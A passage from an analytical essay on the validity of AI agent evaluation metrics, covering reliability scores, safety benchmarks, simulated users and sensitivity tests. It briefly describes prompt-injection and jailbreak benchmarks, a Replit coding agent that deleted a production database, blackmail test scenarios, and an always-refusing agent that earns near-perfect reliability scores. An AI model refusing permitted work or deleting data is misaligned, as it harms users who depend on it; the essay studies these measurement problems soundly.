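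"Necessary" is too strong for some uses. An airline that only wants to predict next month's success rate can estimate it from past outcomes if the agent and the kinds of request stay the same. Better design can also separate agent A from agent B by outcome alone, if the evaluator blocks every route in some episodes and scores the agent on whether it escalates. The claim is much more convincing when someone wants to know why an agent failed, or whether it reached a correct result in an unacceptable way. Fixing the scenario establishes which response was right, while the trace shows which one the agent gave.

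How accurate the labels have to be depends on the claim. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a few confirmed incidents may be enough for a safety evaluation. In a search for cases of a coding agent deleting databases, a person can easily check each suspected case, so the search should miss as few as possible, even if it raises many false alarms. A claim that one agent escalates prematurely twice as often as another needs more accurate labels, because both missed cases and false alarms can distort the comparison, especially if the labels are less accurate for one agent than for the other.

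## Comparing a score with accuracy, other measures and deployment

An evaluator can also look for convergent and discriminant evidence without opening a single trace, by comparing a metric with other measures.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Two scores can agree because they measure the same property or because they come from the same method. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to tell these cases apart. The evaluator measures at least two properties ("traits"), each by at least two methods, and tabulates the correlation between every pair of scores. A correlation of 1 means that the two scores rise together in a straight line, 0 means that they have no straight-line relation, and −1 means that one falls in a straight line as the other rises.

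Suppose an evaluator scores a group of airline agents on refusing forbidden requests and on recovering from tool faults. A program that checks the final database produces one score for each trait, and an LLM judge that reads the trace produces another. The correlations, which are invented, might look like this:

| | Refusal, program | Recovery, program | Refusal, judge | Recovery, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
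| Refusal, program | (0.90) | | | |
| Recovery, program | 0.30 | (0.85) | | |
| Refusal, judge | **0.70** | 0.15 | (0.90) | |
| Recovery, judge | 0.10 | **0.65** | 0.35 | (0.85) |

The figures in parentheses show how consistent each score is when the evaluator repeats the measurement. The bold figures are correlations between different methods of measuring the same trait, and they should be the highest after those in parentheses. Correlations between different traits measured by the same method (0.30 and 0.35) should be lower, and those between different traits measured by different methods (0.10 and 0.15) should be the lowest. The table follows this pattern, which supports both metrics.

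Now suppose the judge is biased toward polite agents and scores them higher on both traits. The 0.35 might rise to 0.80, above both bold figures. The judge's "refusal" and "recovery" scores would then mostly measure politeness, and nobody could see this from its scores for either trait alone.

For most agent metrics, nobody has the data to fill in such a table. Rabanser and colleagues measure each property in only one way. For example, they measure robustness as a ratio of accuracies and predictability from the agent's own ratings. Seven of their twelve metrics also depend on the pass-or-fail verdicts that determine accuracy, so some correlation between those metrics and accuracy could come from the shared method.

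### Accuracy and reliability on the public leaderboard

The discriminant test matters most for the claim that reliability is distinct from accuracy. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper*, a blog post announcing the study, that accuracy is about how often an agent fails and reliability is about what its failures are like. They say they designed the metrics so that gains in accuracy wouldn't automatically raise reliability.

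Princeton publishes no correlations between the two, but anyone can calculate them from the 15 rows of its leaderboard:

| Score | Correlation with accuracy | 95% interval | Lowest and highest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.92 | 0.77 to 0.97 | 0.69, 0.87 |
| Predictability | 0.93 | 0.80 to 0.98 | 0.43, 0.84 |
| Consistency | 0.54 | 0.04 to 0.82 | 0.69, 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.31 | −0.24 to 0.71 | 0.84, 0.99 |
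| Safety (not part of the overall score) | 0.81 | 0.52 to 0.94 | 0.77, 1.00 |

Across these agents, the overall score is close to a restatement of accuracy, mainly because of predictability. Predictability varies far more between agents than consistency or robustness does, so it has the most influence on the overall score, which is a plain average of the three, and accounts for about three quarters of that score's covariance with accuracy. Predictability is related to accuracy partly because of how the Brier score is calculated. The average of consistency and robustness alone correlates with accuracy at only 0.55. AUROC, which measures whether an agent is more confident when it is right, correlates with accuracy at 0.53.

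The data can't support precise estimates. The panel has only 15 agents, all running on models from three companies, and several of those models are successive versions of the same product. The intervals in the table are too narrow because they assume the agents are unrelated. The published scores are also rounded to two decimals, and each row combines two benchmarks, even though Rabanser and colleagues report a weaker link between accuracy and reliability on GAIA than on τ-bench. The newest models in the panel date from May 2026, so it provides no direct evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

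A correlation also depends on how varied the panel is. This panel ranges from an agent that solves 17% of its tasks to one that solves 80%. Among the six most accurate agents, which all solve at least 66%, the correlation between accuracy and reliability drops to about 0.34, and the most reliable agent ranks fourth in accuracy. Someone choosing among strong agents therefore can't infer their reliability ranking from their accuracy. But the reliability scores of those six agents range only from 0.84 to 0.87, and differences that small may not matter.

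Outcome consistency tends to be lowest at middling accuracy. A linear correlation can miss this kind of dependence, so the correlation between the two (0.43) understates how much accuracy constrains consistency.

Two constructs can be strongly correlated and still be different, as height and weight are in children. Better training could plausibly make agents both more accurate and better at judging their own work. Under Campbell and Fiske's test, predictability should correlate more with another measure of predictability than with accuracy. Running that test here would require measuring the same 15 agents' predictability by a second method, such as having users forecast which tasks each agent will fail.

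### The case for a separate score

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability is not redundant with accuracy, because two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, one on a fixed set of tasks and the other on a different set each time. They accept that reliability would be redundant for a perfect agent, which always succeeds and can safely claim to be certain, but note that current agents are far from perfect.

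On the leaderboard, one agent with an accuracy of 50.3% has a reliability score of 0.80, while another with an accuracy of 52.8% has a score of 0.73. Most of the difference in reliability comes from robustness (0.99 against 0.85) and predictability (0.71 against 0.62). However, the less accurate agent has much lower outcome consistency, at 0.55 against 0.73. So the agent with the higher overall score is the one whose successes and failures are harder to repeat, which is nearly the opposite of the example that Rabanser and colleagues use to justify measuring reliability. This seems to me a better argument for publishing the separate scores than their average.

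They also reply that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability rose only a little. On GAIA, Princeton found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors. These results are compatible with a correlation of 0.92 between accuracy and reliability, because a correlation doesn't measure slope. On the leaderboard, reliability rises by only about 0.026 for every ten percentage points of accuracy.

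But the slopes are in different units. Every agent already has a robustness of at least 0.84, so that component can't rise by more than 0.16, whereas the weakest agent has 83 points of accuracy left to gain. Between the least and most reliable agents, accuracy rises by 58 points and reliability by 18. As shares of the distance to a perfect score, those gains are 70% for accuracy and 58% for reliability, so reliability still lags, but by much less.

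Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. If their linear trend continued, agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years. They don't believe that forecast, because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. They also concede that reliability might stop mattering if accuracy got high enough, though for unsupervised high-stakes work they put that threshold at 99.9% to 99.999%.

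### Overlap between the dimensions

A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, asked for an analysis of this kind. The reviewer was concerned that if consistent agents also tend to be well calibrated, the overall score counts the same quality twice.

On the leaderboard, the dimensions overlap less with each other than the worry suggests. Consistency and predictability correlate at 0.42, predictability and robustness at 0.29, and consistency and robustness at 0.18. Some of this overlap may come from accuracy, and partial correlation can test that. It asks how two scores are related among agents with the same value of a third. If r₁₂ is the correlation between two scores and r₁₃ and r₂₃ are their correlations with the third, the partial correlation is

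(r₁₂ − r₁₃r₂₃) ÷ √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²)).

The correlation between consistency and predictability is 0.42, but it falls to −0.27 after adjusting for accuracy, which is indistinguishable from zero with 15 agents. The positive correlation seems to exist because more accurate agents do better on both scores.

That mostly answers the reviewer, but it raises a different problem. The three dimensions don't correlate well, as they should if they were all symptoms of one underlying quality. "Reliability" is therefore better understood as an index, like a cost-of-living index, which combines the prices of bread and rent without assuming that they move together. An index can be useful, but someone has to defend the choice of components and weights, because they can't be derived from the data.

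### Safety benchmarks that rank models differently

With safety scores, a developer may treat one benchmark as a substitute for another. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested whether that works. They compared three benchmarks on the same 18 models, all released in 2024 or 2025:

- R-Judge asks the model to decide whether a recorded trace is unsafe. Specificity is the share of harmless traces that it correctly calls harmless.
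- InjecAgent hides an attacker's instructions in the results of tool calls. Robustness is the share of valid responses in which the attack fails.
- AgentHarm gives the agent malicious tasks. Safety is 1 minus the harm score.

Each of the first three models below comes top on one benchmark.

| Model | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent robustness | AgentHarm safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
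| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama 3.1 8B ranks as the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm but the worst on R-Judge, where it labels 96% of harmless traces unsafe. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect an inability to carry out the harmful tasks.

Recognizing danger in another agent's trace, resisting hidden instructions and declining malicious tasks are different skills, so there was little reason to expect the benchmarks' rankings to match. Wang and colleagues don't conclude that any of the benchmarks is invalid, but the mismatch shows that no single score should be quoted as an agent's "safety".

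Their study also shows that a small panel of models can easily produce a false pattern. With seven models, specificity on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between recognizing harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks. (These are Spearman correlations, which compare rankings instead of raw scores.) With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The +0.02 isn't stable either, since removing one developer's models moves it to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on the developer.

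Similarly, the correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, fell from 0.85 on the first nine models to 0.16 on 20. The leaderboard correlations for consistency and robustness come from a panel of only 15 models, so a larger panel could change them a lot.

Whether R-Judge passes a discriminant test against general knowledge also depends on which of its scores the tester picks. On the same R-Judge answers, balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to harmless and unsafe traces, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU.

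### Why finding no association proves little

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the safety scores correlate with other outcomes after controlling for general knowledge, which they measured by combining MMLU with GPQA, a set of hard science questions. To compute this partial rank correlation, they ranked the models on each score, fitted a line predicting each ranking from the knowledge ranking, and correlated the residuals.

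General knowledge correlated at 0.60 with success on τ²-bench's retail tasks. After the adjustment, none of the safety scores had a clear association with that success, with estimates from −0.23 to +0.19. This might look like discriminant evidence that the safety scores measure something other than competence.

With only about 20 models, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value was about 0.62 or more, so it would often have missed a true correlation of 0.4. The interval for AgentHarm, which allows for similarity between models from the same developer, runs from −0.79 to +0.23. Wang and colleagues therefore say that the result does not establish discriminant validity. Their adjustment also covers only knowledge, so two scores could still be correlated because both depend on an agent's skill at planning and using tools.

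One association stood out, an adjusted correlation of 0.72 across 19 models between safety on AgentHarm and safety on StrongREJECT. StrongREJECT is a set of forbidden prompts, which the team wrapped in three known jailbreaks. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, these benchmarks measure the same trait in two settings, malicious tasks with tools and malicious prompts without them. AgentHarm safety had an adjusted correlation of only 0.13 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional office scenarios.

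There is decent convergent evidence that AgentHarm measures willingness to comply with harmful requests, but little that it measures safety more broadly. Even the 0.72 needs some caution, because its interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests also used graders from OpenAI, so the methods aren't fully independent. Two models were excluded because they couldn't complete AgentHarm's tool loop. If both are assumed to have scored 0.90 for safety, the interval includes zero.

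### Latent factors and the shortage of models

Researchers with many scores can go beyond comparing pairs. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, explains latent-factor models, which psychologists use to infer a few hidden properties from many test scores. The basic equation for each model or person is

x = Lf + e.

x is the list of observed scores, and f is the shorter list of hidden properties, or factors. L is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each score depends on each factor, and e is error. Convergent evidence means that two refusal benchmarks have high loadings on the same factor, and discriminant evidence means that a fault-recovery benchmark has a low loading on that factor.

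Factor analysis needs scores from many models. Kearns describes a study by Burnell and colleagues that fitted three factors to the scores of 29 language models. Its three-factor solution scored 0.70 on a standard index of fit, while social scientists usually look for at least 0.90. The largest factor, which Burnell and colleagues named "comprehension", correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Even with 591 models, Ilić and Gignac couldn't separate the abilities they had taken from a theory of human intelligence. Instead, they found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores.

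Kearns argues that factors like these are often stand-ins for model size. Human test-takers have no comparable design parameter that affects nearly everything they do. The thesis proposes a statistical model in which an AI model's size influences its hidden abilities, and those abilities influence its scores with some error. On a large public leaderboard, this statistical model fitted the data better than an ordinary factor model and predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than an approach based on scaling laws.

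Agent metrics are far from that. A three-factor model of Princeton's twelve metrics would have up to 36 loadings to estimate from 15 agents. More runs per agent would make each score less noisy but wouldn't increase the number of agents. Kearns's model also requires model sizes, which the companies behind the leading models don't publish. Wang and colleagues tried an exploratory factor analysis on their 18 models, and a standard test supported no factors.

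More models wouldn't solve everything, because language models aren't a population the way people are. As Kearns points out, companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and each generation soon replaces the last. A factor found among 2024 models may not exist among 2027 models.

### Simulated and real users

None of these comparisons shows whether a score predicts what happens when people use the agent. τ-bench replaces the customer with a language model, so a basic check is to put real people in that role.

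Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, did this for 18 of the retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent and participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first compared simulators on the full set of retail tasks. The agent's success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. This nine-point gap between simulators is large enough to reverse many leaderboard rankings.

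For the comparison with people, the team chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from tasks the agent never solved with a simulated customer to tasks it always solved. The simulated success rate on this set is therefore 50% by construction. With American participants, the rate was 45.2%. The overall difference was only 4.8 points because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out, while the gap within each difficulty level averaged 15.1 points. For example, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks with a simulated success rate of 0%, and with 39.0% on tasks with a simulated rate of 60%.

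Luck probably explains some of the first gap, because the team sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs, and a task can fail all five even if its true success rate is well above zero. Luck is a poor explanation for the second gap. The agent solves about 68% of all retail tasks with simulated customers, so chance would, if anything, have raised the success rate of tasks that first scored 60%.

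The simulator was a worse substitute for some people than for others:

| American participants | Success with real users | Average gap from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| White speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| Black speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

The difference in success was largest among participants aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), although the group with the 33.4% rate had only 22 people. The average gap was 18.9 points for both younger Indian participants and African American Vernacular English speakers of the same age. A company that relied on the simulated score would therefore make its largest errors about customers whom the agent already serves badly.

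*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found that the agent succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators than with people. It compared 31 simulators with 451 people, who did all 165 τ-bench tasks with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of episodes with people and 77.8% with one of the general-purpose simulators. Simulated customers were politer than people, gave more details up front and complained less. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its turns were short, compared with 29% of people's.

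Zhou and colleagues used these findings to write a prompt meant to make GPT-5-mini a more human simulator. With the prompt, some of its habits moved closer to people's, but it resembled them less overall.

Testing with people has its own problems, because the participants in both studies were acting out written instructions. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulators. A participant who misreads the instructions fails the task, whereas a real customer knows what they want. But real customers also forget order numbers and change their minds, and an agent that copes with this is more dependable in the way that matters to a shop.

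Zhou and colleagues also asked the participants whether the agent had succeeded. Participants said yes in 70.6% of the episodes that native scoring marked as failures, and no or only partly in 33% of those it marked as successes. Given the overall success rate, these figures imply that users and native scoring agreed on about 53% of episodes, roughly what chance would produce.

I think native scoring still has some value, because the users' verdicts have obvious faults too. Users can't see the database, so they may miss a wrong change. A customer has good reason to be pleased when a forbidden cancellation goes through, and may well report a correct refusal as a failed task. The study also used the full set of tasks, including those with wrong answer keys. Customer satisfaction and correct agent behavior are different constructs, and anyone deploying an agent needs to know about both.

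Both studies leave open whether simulated users rank agents in the right order, because each compared simulated users with people on only one agent. If every agent scored about 14 points lower with real customers, τ-bench would still be fine for choosing between them, but it would mislead a team deciding whether to launch one. Zhou and colleagues sensibly suggest testing agents broadly with simulators, then having people do a smaller set of tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

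*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) treats errors in tasks, simulation and judging as losses that multiply. An evaluation that keeps 70% of the valid signal in its tasks, 80% in its simulation and 75% in its judging keeps at most 42% overall. Caban presents this as a heuristic, not a theorem, and the retail results show one reason for caution. The simulator was off by 15 points at a typical difficulty level but by only five on average, because errors at different levels partly cancelled. The size of the simulation loss therefore depends on whether someone uses the scores for each level or the average.

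### Scores and outcomes after launch

The most useful criterion evidence would come from deployed agents. An airline could check whether reliability scores recorded before launch predict wrongly cancelled bookings better than accuracy alone does. None of the studies described here runs this kind of test on the Princeton metrics.

Rabanser and colleagues offer weaker evidence from three public failures, including one in which a Replit coding agent deleted a production database. They match each failure to metrics that could have revealed the weakness behind it, and conclude that systematic evaluation could have caught all of these weaknesses before release. But they didn't run the metrics on those agents, and with twelve metrics to choose from, almost any failure would match at least one.

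Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, connect scores to users' later behaviour, using logs from 1,136 real users of a Chinese-language business-analysis agent that their own team operates. When a session ended with the agent failing to deliver an answer, the user's next session repeated the request in 38.6% of cases, compared with 6.4% after a success, so a logged failure predicts something that users care about.

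Ren and Ahn have much less evidence for their finer-grained scores. In a sample of 107 sessions, their rules classed 13 as "blocked" and 14 as "smooth". Users redid two of the blocked sessions (15%) and none of the smooth ones. The difference is in the expected direction, but the numbers are small, and Ren and Ahn say it isn't significant.

Ren and Ahn's data also show that an outcome from deployment needs validating like any other measure. They first counted a return within seven days as a good sign. But users returned more often after a failure (79.1%) than after a success (60.4%), presumably because many still needed their answer. When they excluded sessions that repeated an earlier request, the rates were 47.5% after a failure and 55.7% after a success, with overlapping intervals. They acknowledge that part of this reversal comes from the new definition, which removes the kind of return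 that failures cause.

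## Sensitivity analysis

In a sensitivity analysis, the evaluator deliberately changes one thing and recomputes the score. This requires only the scoring software, whereas checking scores against outcomes after launch requires real customers and a long wait. A safety score should fall if the agent starts cancelling bookings it should leave alone, but stay the same if only the wording of its messages changes. The evaluator can also keep the agents unchanged and vary the analysis, for example the weights in an average, to see whether the same agent still ranks first.

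### Agents with fixed behaviour

The simplest test uses a script that does the same thing on every task, so the evaluator can easily work out what the score should be before running it.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) tests τ-bench with two trivial agents. An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. It passes whenever the correct outcome is an unchanged database and the replies need no particular text, as in one task where the user asks to cancel a flight and get a refund. An agent that outputs all the data passes slightly more, 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because it also passes some tasks where the required text is as trivial as "4".

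The do-nothing agent behaves the same way on every run, so its pass^k stays at 38% however many times each task is run. Pass^5 is meant to reward dependable agents, yet the do-nothing agent scores higher on it than the 20.8% average that Kirgis and colleagues found for 13 real agents.

It would be better to report separately the tasks that a do-nothing agent passes, and to check the traces for a refusal before giving credit, than to subtract 38 points from every agent's score. Some agents pass these tasks by reading the policy and properly refusing.

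*CogArena* (2026), a benchmark that puts agents through interactive behavioural experiments, includes a script that presses a random valid key on every trial. Over 100 sessions, scored by the same code as real agents, the script averaged 31.31 on the composite score, partly because it always reached the end of the experiment. An earlier run had shown that random key presses passed some of the benchmark's "signatures" too easily, so the team tightened two, dropped one and replaced another. After these changes, the script passed each signature in fewer than half of its sessions, which the paper says "certifies" that the benchmark discriminates. This claim is too strong because the team had adjusted the signatures using the same kind of script. Another strategy that ignores the task, such as always pressing the same key, might still pass some of them.

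In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that moves databases from Oracle to PostgreSQL. An empty migration outscored the agent on every headline metric they had published up to then, so they made it a general rule to run this kind of check before optimising anything against a metric.

### An always-refusing agent and the twelve metrics

The metrics from Rabanser and colleagues are simple enough to test by hand. Suppose an agent responds to every task with the same refusal, uses no tools, always fails, and always reports zero confidence.

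| Metric | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 1 | Every run fails |
| Trajectory consistency (distribution) | 1 | Every run has the same single action |
| Trajectory consistency (sequence) | 1 | Every run has the same single action |
| Resource consistency | Undefined | It covers only successful runs |
| Fault robustness | Undefined | 0 ÷ 0 |
| Environment robustness | Undefined | 0 ÷ 0 |
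| Prompt robustness | Undefined | 0 ÷ 0 |
| Calibration | 1 | Zero confidence matches zero success |
| Discrimination | Undefined | No successes to compare with failures |
| Brier score | 1 | Every prediction of failure is right |
| Compliance | 1 | The agent breaks no rule |
| Harm severity | Undefined | No violations to average |

(If only tool calls count as actions, the two trajectory scores are undefined too.)

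Six of the twelve metrics give the agent a perfect score, and the other six are undefined. Only the agent's accuracy, which isn't one of the twelve, shows that it is useless. Its overall reliability score depends on how the software handles the undefined values. If the software leaves them out, the agent scores 1.00, above the 0.87 of the best agent on Princeton's leaderboard. If the software counts them as zeros, the agent scores 0.56, below the worst agent's 0.69.

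Letting the agent pass a few tasks removes most of the undefined values, but the overall score still makes no sense. Suppose the policy forbids some requests, so the agent's refusals are occasionally right, and the agent now reports 50% confidence every time. It passes the same tasks on every run, even when tools fail, formats change or instructions are reworded. If its cost and running time also hold steady, its consistency and robustness are both 1. Its Brier-based score is 0.75 at any accuracy, so its overall reliability is (1 + 1 + 0.75) ÷ 3, or 0.92. That is higher than any score on the leaderboard, whether the refusing agent passes 38% of its tasks or 1%. Its discrimination score of 0.5 would reveal the problem, but the overall score doesn't include discrimination.

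Rabanser and colleagues could reply that they intended this. They write that a less capable system can be "highly reliable within its envelope", and an airline could plan around an agent that always refuses. The reply works as long as readers see accuracy next to reliability. It works less well for the minimum consistency and predictability scores that Rabanser and colleagues suggest requiring before launch, since the refusing agent would meet almost any such requirement.

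### Constant answers and prompted responders

The same test works on models that judge traces, as in R-Judge. The benchmark's headline metric is F1, which combines two quantities:

- precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right;
- recall, the share of unsafe traces that the model finds.

F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A model that always answers "unsafe" finds every unsafe trace, so its recall is 1. Its precision is π, the share of traces that are unsafe, which gives

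F1 = 2π/(1 + π).

On R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this model scores 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower (0.30 to 0.57), although all five could tell safe from unsafe traces to some degree.

F1 also fails to separate Llama 3.1 8B, which labels nearly every harmless trace unsafe, from o3-mini, which rarely does. Llama's published figures imply an F1 of about 0.70, and o3-mini's is 0.702. Their balanced accuracies are 0.52 and 0.76, where 0.5 is the score for giving every trace the same label.

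The score also depends on the share of traces that are unsafe. A model that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.89 if 80% of the traces were unsafe and 0.33 if 20% were. Specificity has the opposite flaw. It counts only the safe traces, so a model that always answers "safe" scores 1.

A prompt can also control an agent's behaviour, though less tightly than a script. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a rubric that LLM judges use to score emotional-support conversations. To check the rubric, the researchers prompted five synthetic responders to behave in particular ways and predicted how they would score. Thirteen of the 16 predictions held, which the researchers count as evidence of construct validity.

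All three failures involved the same responder, the one out of five that only refuses, which the total of 13 out of 16 does not show. The rubric may have failed there because it rewards restraint in giving advice, and a refusal contains no advice.

### Edited traces and unchanged behaviour

Scripts are extreme cases, so to test whether a score responds to smaller changes, an evaluator can edit real traces by a known amount. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim et al., 2026) provides a good template, although its metric concerns people rather than agents. The metric estimates how much of a person's work an AI tool took over. If a job took n steps with the tool and would have taken m without it, the score is (m − n)/m, so doing a ten-step job in six steps gives 0.4.

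The sensitivity test removed AI-assisted steps from recorded workflows, which should lower the score. The score fell by 6.9%, 9.0% and 12.9% when 5%, 10% and 20% of the steps were edited. The stability test paraphrased the steps, used other models to compute the score, and changed how much reasoning those models did. None of these changes should affect the score, and it stayed about the same.

The falls are in the right direction, but the three points lie almost on a straight line that would still show a fall of about 5% with no steps removed. Rounding may explain this if even the lightest edit removed at least one step from a short workflow. Anyone copying the design should include a sham edit that passes a trace through the same editing process without changing its content.

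To test an airline agent's compliance score, the evaluator could start with 200 traces that people have checked and found free of violations. In 20 of them, the evaluator replaces the agent's refusal with a forbidden cancellation. Compliance should fall from 1.00 to 0.90. If it falls only to 0.96, the judge has found eight of the 20 violations. The evaluator then rewords the agent's messages and changes the customers' names in the clean traces. Compliance should stay at 1.00.

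Some scores change even when the same evaluation is repeated. Grynets and colleagues gave one of their LLM judges the same items again at a temperature of zero, and it changed its verdict on 16.2% of them. Replacing the judge can have a bigger effect. In *Inquesto Score*, Baali and Raj (2026) scored simulated phone calls to a billing-support agent and then repeated the judging with another model. The two judges agreed on 82% of decisions about whether the caller's goal was met, but on only 68% of decisions about whether the agent had lost track of a correction.

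Baali and Raj also ran what amounts to a sensitivity test on the agent itself. They kept the language model, Qwen2.5 7B, fixed and changed only how long the software waits during a silence before treating the caller's turn as over. A short wait makes the agent interrupt callers and answer half-finished requests.

| Wait | Calls passed | Calls passed, ignoring timing failures in the audio |
|---|---|---|
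| 400 ms | 24% | 61% |
| 700 ms | 39% | 56% |
| 1,100 ms | 45% | 58% |

The full score nearly doubles as interruptions become less frequent. A score based on the transcripts alone hardly changes, and it is highest for the agent that interrupts most.

### The overall reliability score and its weights

Sensitivity analysis can also test whether a conclusion holds under other choices that an analyst could reasonably have made. For example, Rabanser and colleagues calculate their overall score as the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. They leave out safety because an average could hide rare, severe violations, and they prefer to treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint. Adding safety as a fourth, equally weighted component wouldn't change the order of the top six agents on the leaderboard.

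Equal weights for the three dimensions produce very unequal weights for the metrics inside them:

| Metric | Weight in the overall score |
|---|---|
| Brier score | 1/3 |
| Outcome consistency | 1/9 |
| Resource consistency | 1/9 |
| Each of the three robustness scores | 1/9 |
| Each of the two trajectory scores | 1/18 |
| Calibration, discrimination, compliance, harm severity | 0 |

The Brier score has three times the weight of outcome consistency, although outcome consistency is probably closer to what most people mean by reliability. Rabanser and colleagues list their aggregation among the study's "subjective design choices" and say that other weights may be appropriate in other settings.

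The top two agents on Princeton's leaderboard show how much this can matter:

| | Leader | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Robustness | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| **Equal weights** | **0.867** | **0.863** |
| **Weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25** | **0.855** | **0.858** |
| **Equal weight for each of the eight metrics that count** | **0.869** | **0.876** |

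The agent that leads under equal weights falls behind the runner-up once the weight on consistency passes 43%, with the rest split evenly among the other dimensions. Averaging the eight underlying metrics directly also puts the runner-up first. So does rescaling each dimension so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1, a common way to stop the dimension with the widest spread from dominating.

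These gaps are all too small to mean much. The published scores are rounded to two decimals, so each could be off by up to 0.005 in either direction, and the gap between two averages could be off by up to 0.01. The leader's advantage is only 0.003, and running the benchmarks again could easily change it too. The leaderboard therefore doesn't show which of these two agents is more reliable.

If one agent scores at least as high as another on all three dimensions and higher on one, it will rank at least as high under any weights. This is the case for 51 of the 105 pairs of agents on the leaderboard, but for only 4 of the 15 pairs among the top six. The ranking therefore separates strong agents from weak ones fairly well, but the order among the strong agents, where a buyer most needs help, depends mostly on how the analyst weights the dimensions.

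### Changing what counts as a success

An analyst also decides which runs count. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, combined four scaffolds with several models on six benchmarks. Their main score gives credit for a solved task only if the run also ended normally and handed over a result that the grader could read. On 180 attempts at software repairs by the model MiniMax M3, this requirement changes which of two scaffolds looks better:

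| Scaffold | Solved | Solved in a run that ended properly |
|---|---|---|
| DeepAgents | 56 | 46 |
| Codex CLI | 55 | 55 |

Either count could be right, depending on how the agent is used. A developer watching the agent can recover a working repair from a crashed run, but an automated pipeline that waits for the run to end properly may never receive it.

The overall ranking of the scaffolds across models and benchmarks is more robust. OpenCode comes first, followed by Pi CLI, Codex CLI and DeepAgents, whether or not a run has to end properly. Zhang and colleagues also recalculated the ranking nine times, leaving out one model or benchmark each time, and OpenCode always came first. The other three changed order in four of the nine recalculations, and without one long-context benchmark, Codex CLI fell from third to last. These results are therefore good evidence that OpenCode was the best of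 the four on this set of tests, but not that Pi CLI was second.

### Moving the severity threshold

Baali and Raj test a different choice: how bad a failure has to be before the whole call counts as failed. They grade events from cosmetic to critical. Their published score counts a call as a pass if the caller's goal was met and nothing worse than a "degraded experience" happened, such as the agent talking over the caller once. They tested 13 configurations on 306 calls each, and the table shows five of them.

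| Configuration | Degraded experience also fails a call | Published threshold | Only material risk or worse fails a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, 1,100 ms wait | 44% | 45% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, run locally | 18% | 36% | 58% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3% | 26% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10% | 14% | 18% |

The order of the configurations changes with the threshold in their own table, although they write that it is "stable across thresholds" and that the threshold therefore decides only how strict the test is. Claude Haiku moves from sixth place to first when only material risks count, and Claude Sonnet moves from joint tenth to second. Across all 13 configurations, the rank correlation with the most lenient column above is about 0.49 for the published scores and about 0.15 for the strictest column.

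The order changes because the models fail in different ways. Most of Haiku's calls contained a reply that took more than three seconds, which counts as a functional failure, but Haiku had only seven events that posed a material risk or worse, compared with 86 for Qwen2.5 7B with the longest wait. A bank worried about wrong information and impostors has good reason to prefer Haiku, while a company whose callers hang up after a long silence may prefer Qwen. The Claude models also ran through a hosted gateway that added to the delay, so a company with a faster connection might get different results at the published threshold.

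### Averages, products and minimums

Once the components and thresholds are fixed, the way of combining them can still change a ranking. The main options differ in how far a strength can make up for a weakness:

- An arithmetic mean lets a gain of 0.1 on one component cancel a loss of 0.1 on another.
- A geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores) works in proportions, so doubling one score cancels halving another, and a single zero makes the total zero.
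- A plain product ranks agents in the same order as an unweighted geometric mean but gives lower numbers.
- A minimum ignores everything except the weakest component.

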